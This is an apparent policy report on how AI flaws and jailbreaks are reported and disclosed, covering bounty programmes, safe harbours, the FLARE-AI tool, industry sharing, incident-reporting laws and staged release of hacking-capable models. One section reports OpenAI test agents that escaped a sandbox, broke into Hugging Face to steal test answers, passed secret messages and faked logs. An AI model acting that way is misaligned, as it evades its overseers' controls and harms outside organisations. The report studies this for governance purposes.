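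OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) began in April with a prize of $25,000. To win it, a researcher had to find one prompt that made the model answer all five biological safety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into an ongoing private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6, and doubled the prize to $50,000.

Both companies require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's participants may say they belong to the programme, but they need the company's consent to reveal a jailbreak, even one it has fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers prompts, the model's replies and all findings. If the biologist joins either programme, she may be unable to warn the other companies. Anthropic has separate rules for ordinary security flaws, under which it promises never to restrict reports to other organisations and asks finders to report the flaw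 to each company affected.

In Gleave and Barton-Cooper's article, Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with it. Money and early access to the test questions are two reasons to sign. But researchers who want to publish, or to warn everyone affected, have good reason not to.

Neither company reports on its programme page how many jailbreaks it has paid for. The best public evidence is still the result of Anthropic's open challenge in February 2025. Without similar figures for the current programmes, outsiders cannot tell whether the filters are strong or whether few skilled people are testing them.

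Anthropic is more open about jailbreaks for hacking than about biological and chemical ones. In July 2026 it started a programme on HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Finders are not paid, but they don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may tell other vendors, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute this openness to outside pressure after the US government suspended access to the model over an alleged jailbreak, within days of its launch. They want the same terms for biological and chemical jailbreaks.

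Anthropic also published a draft severity scale for these reports, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Reviewers score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different targets or tasks it works on
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
- how easily attackers could discover it

For example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021 but would rate CJS-0 today, because every scanner already detects that flaw. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it, which limits a developer's ability to play down a report. However, a developer that does its own scoring can still choose low scores at the start.

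### Will the company sue, or close the account?

Testing for jailbreaks usually means asking a model for forbidden material, which breaks the terms of use. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

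Among the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, 67 per cent of those that mentioned AI flaws included a safe harbour, compared with 18 per cent of the others. But a safe harbour does not necessarily cover jailbreaks. In its rules of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research into flaws in its infrastructure and code, and it alone decides what counts as good faith. The same rules put jailbreaks out of scope, so the biologist cannot be sure that the promise protects her. OpenAI's 2024 rules were clearer because their safe harbour included research on model behaviour, even though the bounty did not pay for it.

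HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to exempt researchers from some of its terms of service. The exemption matters because a promise not to sue does not stop a company from closing a researcher's account. The company also agrees to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised research. HackerOne says a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, or withdraw the protection afterwards.

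Each company must opt in to this protection, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research is on by default in new programmes. When HackerOne announced the AI safe harbour, it named no AI developer that had adopted it. The AI safe harbour field is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May rules, but this is only weak evidence that Anthropic had not adopted it, because the field for the older safe harbour is blank too. The protection covers only the adopting company's own systems, so the biologist would need it from all four.

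### Twelve reporting systems

The biologist's difficulties are common. For the FLARE-AI study, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security organisations and public databases of AI failures. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI companies and 14 academics. Security researchers tested early versions of a new form by reporting real flaws they had already found.

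The study identified five problems:

- Many researchers did not know that reporting channels existed, or could not tell how they worked. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, while nine provided a route to public disclosure.
- The systems accept different flaws and classify them differently. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, for example, but its bounty covers only three.
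- The forms range from seven fields to 53, and many still omit what engineers need. Most ask for the name of the model but have no set place for the version or the product through which the person used it.
- Eight systems have some process for passing reports on, but the study found little evidence that AI developers share them with competitors.
- Only one system, the AI Incident Database, gives guidance on sexual images of children, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence.

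The fourth problem is the most serious for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. A company that receives the report can fix its own product without warning the others, which leaves theirs vulnerable. The person who reported the jailbreak may never learn that the other companies weren't told.

### One form, many recipients

The same team built FLARE-AI, a free, open-source reporting tool. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. The first two answers determine which questions come next. If the third answer is yes, the report ends and the tool directs the person to the appropriate authorities.

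FLARE-AI would require the biologist to complete six fields, though she could fill in up to 30. The security forms of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC require a combined 30 or 31 answers. FLARE-AI then produces a file that other organisations' computers can read. She can download it and send it herself, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies, databases and coordinators. The tool suggests recipients based on the models she named and does not keep a copy of the report.

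CERT/CC, MITRE, Hugging Face (which hosts open-weight models), the AI Incident Database, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all helped design FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues say that several of them have committed to connecting their systems to it. For other organizations, FLARE-AI can send the report to an official email address, but nobody there may have agreed to read it, so a report to SpaceXAI could end the same way as Barton-Cooper's.

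CERT/CC has the most developed arrangement for reporting AI flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports go into VINCE, CERT/CC's system for handling software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC staff and the university's AI security response team review each report. If it warrants action, they contact the affected developers and the companies that build products on their models. They can also publish a note or assign a CVE number. Jailbreaks are more likely to get a note, because CVE's rules leave their status unclear and OpenAI excludes them from its own numbering policy.

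It is too early to tell whether FLARE-AI helps. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes the website as a demo, and the team has not published figures on its use. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates and response times to future research. The trials with researchers helped make the form easier to use but cannot show that developers will fix more flaws.

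### Who decides what counts as a flaw?

Developers may dispute the flaws reported to them, so Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to settle disagreements. Under their plan for coordinated flaw disclosure, the developer first publishes a model card, which describes what the model is for and what it should do. Someone who finds a flaw then submits statistical evidence that the model behaves differently. If the developer disagrees, the panel decides. Organisers tested this approach in 2024 at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, where participants received detailed model cards and a panel ruled on disputed reports.

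Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) summarises a different proposal, which Longpre and a partly overlapping group of colleagues made in March 2025. They wanted standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with a safe harbour at every major developer, and a shared centre to pass each report to everyone affected. FLARE-AI supplies the standard report and does some of the centre's work. It does not judge disputes, and it cannot provide a safe harbour, which only developers or lawmakers can grant.

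The shared centre would help the biologist more than the panel would, since nobody would seriously deny that her jailbreak is a flaw. The panel would be more useful for complaints about bias, or about flattery like GPT-4o's, where the developer may insist that the model is working as intended. Gleave and Barton-Cooper would combine the two functions in a clearinghouse that also grades severity, sets embargoes and pays developer-funded bounties. Companies would then no longer judge flaws in their own systems, provided the clearinghouse did not become too dependent on the companies that fund it.

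Both proposals call for evidence of how often a flaw appears, and the strength of that evidence depends on the number of attempts. OpenAI, for example, requires that a prompt injection attack work at least half the time. If an attack works 40 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, a finder who tries it five times has a 32 per cent chance of seeing it meet that threshold. With 100 attempts, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. A report that gives only a percentage, without the number of attempts, could therefore mislead the people who have to act on it.

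### Floods, dangerous evidence and secrecy

Easier reporting could overwhelm the recipients, as it did curl's maintainers. A tool that sends one report to many companies could make this worse. If 20 companies each spend an hour checking a false report, they waste 20 hours in total, whereas a coordinator that checked it first would waste one. It makes sense to send most reports through a coordinator, as long as the coordinator has enough staff. Developers can also rerun a reported prompt automatically, although an expert may still have to judge whether the answer is dangerous. Anthropic's security bounty requires a working demonstration and lets staff close unverified reports written by AI.

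The evidence can be dangerous. To prove that her jailbreak works, the biologist might have to send the model's instructions for handling a pathogen, and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. FLARE-AI reduces one risk by not storing reports, but it cannot control what recipients do with them. Its form has an optional field for a session identifier, which lets a developer find the conversation in its own records. She could give each company the identifier for its own model and leave out the dangerous text. This would not work for an open-weight model running on her own computer, because the developer has no record of the conversation.

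Publication is harder to settle, because a developer may only be able to make a jailbreak less reliable. Publishing the full prompt after 90 days could then give attackers a method that still works or that they could easily adapt. This is a good argument for keeping some prompts secret indefinitely, but not for concealing that the jailbreak existed, how severe it was, or how long the company took to respond.

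Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose agreements that draw roughly this line. Full prompts and harmful answers would stay confidential, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. They could also tell governments and other affected developers about the flaw. Under such terms, the biologist could join Anthropic's bounty and still warn Google, a decision the present agreements leave to the company that pays her.

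## What do AI developers tell governments and one another?

If the biologist signs Anthropic's bounty agreement, she may be unable to warn Google about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, though Anthropic can still warn Google. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that they founded with Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025, all six signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about dangers specific to frontier AI.

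### Sharing among six rivals

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members may exchange:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and tampered training data
- threats to models, such as groups trying to break into them or manipulate them
- "capabilities of concern", such as skill at cyberattacks or at helping to make biological weapons

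The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that recipients may use shared information for only nine purposes, all connected with safety and security. For example, a company may use a jailbreak shared by another member to test its own filters, but not to increase a product's sales.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to its *Progress Update* of February 2026. They have also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test questions for requests that may be innocent or dangerous depending on who is asking. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies. However, it doesn't give the number of reports or an example of a flaw that a company fixed because of one, so outsiders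 cannot verify the claim.

The Forum meets some of the conditions that helped the more successful sharing bodies in cybersecurity. It has only six members, few enough that they can know one another and notice if a company never contributes. They also share an interest in preventing disasters, because all of them could lose customers after a disaster involving one company's model. But the Cyber Threat Alliance requires a minimum contribution from each member, and the Forum has announced no such rule. A commenter notes in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether or how the members enforce it.

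Rivalry probably affects what companies share, because a warning about an unreleased model's new ability shows competitors how far ahead the company is. Sharing a jailbreak reveals little about how a company builds its models. The Forum reports that members have shared all three kinds of information, but its examples are mostly about jailbreaks and defences.

Forum members cooperate more easily against a competitor outside the group. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies use the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models by distillation. This protects their revenue as well as public safety, so it is weak evidence that they would share a discovery that hurt only their own sales.

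Competition law is another obstacle. Six rivals can safely compare jailbreaks, but if they discussed a dangerous ability and then agreed to delay new models, they might look like a cartel limiting supply. The Forum says its procedures keep members within antitrust law. The 2015 information-sharing Act protects exchanges about cyber threats, but Congress wrote it to address attacks on computers, so it may not cover a warning about a model's skill in biology.

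The agreement also leaves out SpaceXAI and every Chinese developer, although many jailbreaks work on their models too. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

### Bodies led by the US government

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to spread warnings about AI security among operators of critical infrastructure. A year later, the White House announced a different body, which links leading AI developers with providers of essential services such as banks, hospitals and energy companies, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In June 2026, the president had ordered the Treasury, the Defense Department, the NSA and the National Cyber Director's office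 to set it up.

The coordination group seems to have taken over part of the proposed centre's job, though the announcement, as Claims Journal reports it, does not mention the centre. The group deals with vulnerabilities that AI systems find in ordinary software. A bank might learn from the group about a flaw in its payment system, and two developers could avoid investigating the same flaw. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the group will handle jailbreaks or other flaws in the models themselves.

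The June order also led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews certain powerful models before release. Officials finished the framework by 1 August and showed it to selected companies, but did not publish it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out, and that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Some secrecy about test questions makes sense, but hiding what a developer has to submit is harder to justify, because a small company can't prepare for a review if only its larger rivals have seen the terms.

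On 4 October President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. CISA, the civilian agency that normally works with infrastructure operators, had no visible role in it (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later CISA still had none, and experts said its absence could hamper the task force's work with those operators (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

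The criticism is reasonable. CISA has lost staff and its information feed disappointed many users, but it already knows the operators. The Washington Examiner reported in October that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the task force, and the NSA helped set up the coordination group. Companies that report flaws to these bodies therefore face the same doubt as those that report to China's ministry, because intelligence agencies may want to use what they learn.

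Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, wants the government to make AI the 17th critical infrastructure sector, with CISA responsible for its cybersecurity. Johnson (2026) explains in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the designation would give AI companies free federal services, including threat intelligence and help responding to attacks. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects agencies to fight over who leads.

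### Three laws compared

Some laws now require developers to report safety incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has enacted a similar law. The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader reporting duty, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with it.

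| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The same | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
| What counts | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | The same | Death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or rights; serious disruption of infrastructure. The code adds serious security breaches |
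| Time limit | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days |
| Who sees the report | Office of Emergency Services, which may inform other officials | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may inform other officials | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
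| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes, since January 2026 | No, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 |

"Catastrophic" harm in the state laws means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's shorter deadline is one of the main differences between its law and California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. If the federal government adopts reporting requirements at least as strict as California's, the state can let developers meet those instead.

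Suppose a developer covered by all three laws discovers on 7 December 2026 that someone has copied the weights of its best public model, but nobody has been hurt. California requires no report, because a theft counts there only if it causes death or injury. New York's law is not yet in force and would not cover the theft either. The EU's code gives the developer five days to report a serious security breach, so its first report is due on 12 December. A developer that had not signed the code might argue that the theft falls outside the Act's own definition, which depends on harm.

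On 11 January the developer learns that the thieves used the model to attack a hospital in Lyon and that a patient died as a result. All three laws now apply. The New York report is due on 14 January, the European one on 21 January and the Californian one on 26 January. If the attack also seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operations, the European deadline moves up to 13 January. If more patients are in imminent danger, New York and California both require a warning within 24 hours.

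By then, the two American states have missed five weeks in which they could have warned hospitals. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act avoids this problem for ordinary products because it requires a report when attackers use a flaw, even if no one is hurt.

### The escape that California's law missed

A real incident exposed the same weakness in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models, including an unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. Agents built on the models used a zero-day to get out, then broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible.

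A California emergency services official told state lawmakers on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm to people or enormous damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

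When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. These findings make the deception hard to dispute, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so two of the three conditions appear to be met. The state could still argue about the third condition, the risk of catastrophe. But a developer may not know whether an event meets that condition until someone has investigated it, and that uncertainty is a poor reason not to report the event.

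The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also chose what the investigators could examine. They looked at 18 days, although the company had noticed irregular activity as early as May, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response. A compulsory report might not have contained much more. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a New York report contains the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. Officials need the power to demand records to find out when OpenAI knew and what it did next. California's attorney general has opened an investigation.

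Anthropic and Meta later disclosed similar incidents, in which their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied.

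Outsiders cannot tell whether any developer has filed an incident report under SB 53. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential portal open to developers and the public. Large developers must also use it to send summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The state will start publishing anonymised summaries of incident reports in 2027, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

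### Compulsion, confidentiality and blame

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California passed SB 53 largely to collect evidence for later policies. A voluntary system supplies that evidence unevenly. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that discloses an incident attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet, which discourages disclosure.

A penalty can change this only if it is large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting to an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lost business. A $1 million penalty would not persuade it to report even if the state were certain to find out. In Europe, a company with a turnover of $50 billion risks a fine of up to $1.5 billion, so reporting would be cheaper if the chance of discovery were higher than

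20 / 1,500 ≈ 1.3 per cent.

Governments can also make reporting cheaper by keeping reports confidential. If confidentiality reduced the developer's loss from reporting from $20 million to $500,000, even the $1 million penalty would make reporting cheaper than staying silent whenever the chance of discovery was above one half.

American aviation goes further by protecting people who admit mistakes. Pilots can send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though accidents and crimes do not qualify. NASA removes names before publishing a report, which works well because many pilots make similar mistakes. Removing names would work less well for frontier AI, because there are so few developers that the details of an incident might reveal the company involved.

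The Frontier Model Forum thinks companies should share near misses through voluntary channels. In its May brief, it argues that a broad duty to report would make serious cases harder to find among trivial ones, and that a short deadline can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have found the cause by then. It also warns that companies would share less with one another if doing so could trigger a duty to report to the government. The Forum's members have an interest in narrow laws, but this last danger is real. A legislature could avoid it by basing the duty on the incident itself, so that telling another company about an incident would not affect whether it must be reported.

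Receiving too many reports is less of a worry here than it was for curl, because only a few companies train frontier models. Arnold and Llerena would cover more incidents but ask for less information at first. In an emergency, the developer would send a simple notice and provide details after dealing with the problem. They also want protection for trade secrets, and minimum standards for risk assessments so that a company can't avoid reporting a danger by not looking for it.

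The Reason Foundation defends the narrow law by arguing that rules should respond to demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones. Escapes like OpenAI's have now happened, so that argument no longer supports leaving them out. A better law would require developers to report escapes and stolen models whether or not anyone was hurt, and would reserve its heaviest penalties for concealment. Developers could report less serious failures confidentially and without penalty.

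### Four ways to govern security

Reports alone do not make a developer protect its models. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of improving security at AI companies. It drew on interviews and seven American systems for enforcing security rules, including those for nuclear plants, chemical plants and health care.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
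|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Approval required for sales to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The first three approaches include a duty to report incidents, but only government-enforced standards also include official inspections and government teams that try to break in. Those checks would make a regulator less dependent on the company's own account, and that dependence was the main weakness in the Hugging Face case. Mitch and colleagues think strict rules may be justified if policymakers believe frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter ones if they do not.

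The United States currently mixes approaches. The states require reports but set no detailed security standards, and the federal review of new models is voluntary. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. Without those two features, the new authority would resemble RAND's third approach, and a developer that disliked its rules could leave.

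### A channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Little is publicly known about how the channel would work, including how serious an incident would have to be for the countries to use it.

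A developer's report to its government could be useful if an AI system did something abroad that looked like an attack by its home country. If agents like OpenAI's escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect the US military. A quick explanation from American officials might prevent retaliation if the Chinese believed it. But American officials could explain the incident only if they knew about it, and the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law that would require the developer to tell them.

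## Should findings about dangerous AI abilities be published?

Laws on AI incidents apply after something has gone wrong. A developer can learn of a danger much earlier, when a test shows that its new model can break into computers or help someone make a biological weapon. No patch will remove such an ability, because it usually comes from the same general skill that makes the model useful. The developer has to decide whom to tell and who may use the model.

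A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model can announce only that the ability exists, publish its test results, show what the model produced, or release the model itself. An announcement mostly warns people, while an exploit or laboratory procedure produced by the model also gives attackers something to use.

### What attackers and defenders learn

Computer security experts often say there is "no security through obscurity". The military has the opposite slogan, "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) set out to explain how both could be right by comparing how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

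Swire argued that publishing a program's code usually helps defenders more than attackers. Software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway, and publicity prompts programmers to fix them. By contrast, an army that published the location of its land mines would help the enemy a great deal and learn little from outsiders.

*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) explains that one factor in Swire's model is how much an attacker learns from each attack. An intruder can attack a copy of a program thousands of times in private and learn from every failure, so hiding the program's design protects it only briefly. Someone crossing a minefield has far fewer chances to learn. Swire rates such factors only as high or low, so people can use his model to see why they disagree, but not to settle a close case.

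### Whether a defence exists

AI researchers had their first large public argument about disclosure in February 2019. OpenAI had built GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, and held back the larger versions because people might use them to produce fake news and reviews. It released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two critics, both master's students at Brown University, built and published their own version to show how easily a malicious group could do so. One of them also drew on software security, pointing out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

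In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn against borrowing disclosure norms from cybersecurity. They agree with Swire that disclosure helps both attackers and defenders, but they also ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether an effective defence exists, and how quickly and cheaply that defence can reach everyone who needs it.

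Publishing a finding most helps people who are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it themselves. A leading intelligence agency may not need the paper, and a novice may not understand it. The form of publication also matters, because ready-made code helps less skilled attackers and a trained model helps those who cannot afford to train one.

Software flaws do well on this test. Other people are likely to find them, vendors can often write a patch within weeks, and many programs install it automatically. By contrast, a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace every lock in each building's system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

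Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to resemble the master key case more closely, because AI can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. No software patch can stop employees from trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects fakes helps only if someone can afford to run it on real calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than in computer security.

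The argument is convincing for fake voices and text. It applies less directly to a model that attacks software, since vendors can still patch the software. In 2020 few people worried about a model that could find thousands of flaws faster than vendors could patch them.

### One finding about hacking, one about biology

Suppose a test shows that a new model can find unknown flaws in common software and write working exploits for them. Under Swire's approach, announcing the result would help defenders more than attackers. Attackers would learn that the method works, which many already suspect, while software companies would learn that they need to search their own code soon. Publishing the exploits would help attackers much more. Releasing the model would help both sides a lot, which is a reason to give it to defenders first.

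Shevlane and Dafoe's questions lead to a similar answer but also show how long the first stage needs to last. Users are protected from each flaw only after its vendor has written a patch and they have installed it. The developer should therefore announce the ability early, report each flaw through coordinated disclosure, and widen access to the model only as users install the patches.

In biology, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) states that models now outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and at working out why an experiment failed. Publishing this statement was reasonable because it gives an attacker little practical help and shows governments that a lack of expertise protects the public less than it used to.

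The protocols themselves are different. A hospital cannot install an update against a new virus, and some viruses resist every attempt at a vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV. They also note that offensive knowledge does not always help defence, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Similarly, instructions for growing a pathogen may not help a doctor much in treating it. Even detailed test results could help an attacker by showing which steps a model does well. An embargo on such details cannot end when a patch is released, because there will be no patch.

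### The case for openness

The best reply in favour of openness is that determined attackers will get the ability anyway, so restrictions mainly hold back people who obey them. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, made this argument when the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) quotes him as saying that the controls affected only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems". The article also notes that Chinese open-weight models were beginning to show similar abilities.

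Shevlane and Dafoe anticipated part of this reply. They think researchers should not excuse a publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. That is good advice when a field can agree on a rule, but it is less useful when some developers publish their models' weights as a matter of policy, because a company that holds back cannot make them do the same.

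The case for openness therefore depends on how far behind those developers are. A restricted release protects almost nobody if they are a week behind, but it gives defenders time to repair a great deal if they are a year behind. The argument is also stronger for hacking than for biology, because more companies with a hacking model can find and fix more flaws, while giving more people a pathogen protocol does not produce a vaccine.

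### An early warning system

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposed a middle course between secrecy and publication for "dual-use" abilities, which can serve both harmful and protective purposes. Anyone who found evidence of such an ability would report it to a clearinghouse called the coordinator. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. The coordinator would pass the important ones to defenders in government and industry, who would investigate further and prepare a response.

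Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can plan attacks on the control systems of water plants. Under the proposal, the developer sends the evidence to the coordinator, which might alert the agency responsible for water, the makers of the control systems and other developers whose models may soon have the same ability. The makers look for weaknesses, and the agency tells plants which connections to close. The model still has the ability, but defenders have had as much time as possible to prepare.

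The coordinator would do much of what CERT/CC does for software, but a report that a model is good at hacking concerns almost every vendor, so the coordinator would have to decide who can use it. It could also repeat the failure of the federal indicator feed if it sent warnings to recipients without the staff to act on them. AI companies did something similar informally in 2026, when they told the US government about their models' progress against encryption.

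### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic applied the idea of a head start for defenders to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, the unusually careful project that Ozment and Schechter studied, let an attacker crash any machine running the system. Another flaw was in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

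Anthropic was more worried about the model's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that the model could turn flaws into parts of an exploit and then join the parts into a complete attack. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the model wrote a working exploit on the first attempt more than 83 per cent of the time.

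Developers can gain publicity by describing their products as dangerous, so outside tests matter. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks and concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement, mainly in multi-step simulated attacks. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. The evidence supports Anthropic's claim about exploits, but not the idea that anyone with the model could break into anything.

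Anthropic did not release the model publicly. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for defence. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

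### Why the confidentiality rules changed

Partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset because they feared that attackers would target them if their weaknesses became known, according to Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*. Anthropic wrote confidentiality protections into its agreements with them. But a partner that had to keep quiet could not warn other companies that used the same flawed product.

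In May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their part in the project. They could also share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, maintainers and the press, if they followed the usual disclosure norms. An Anthropic spokesperson said the change would let information reach people outside the programme "for maximum defensive impact". Banks with access were already passing findings to smaller banks without it, Quartz reports.

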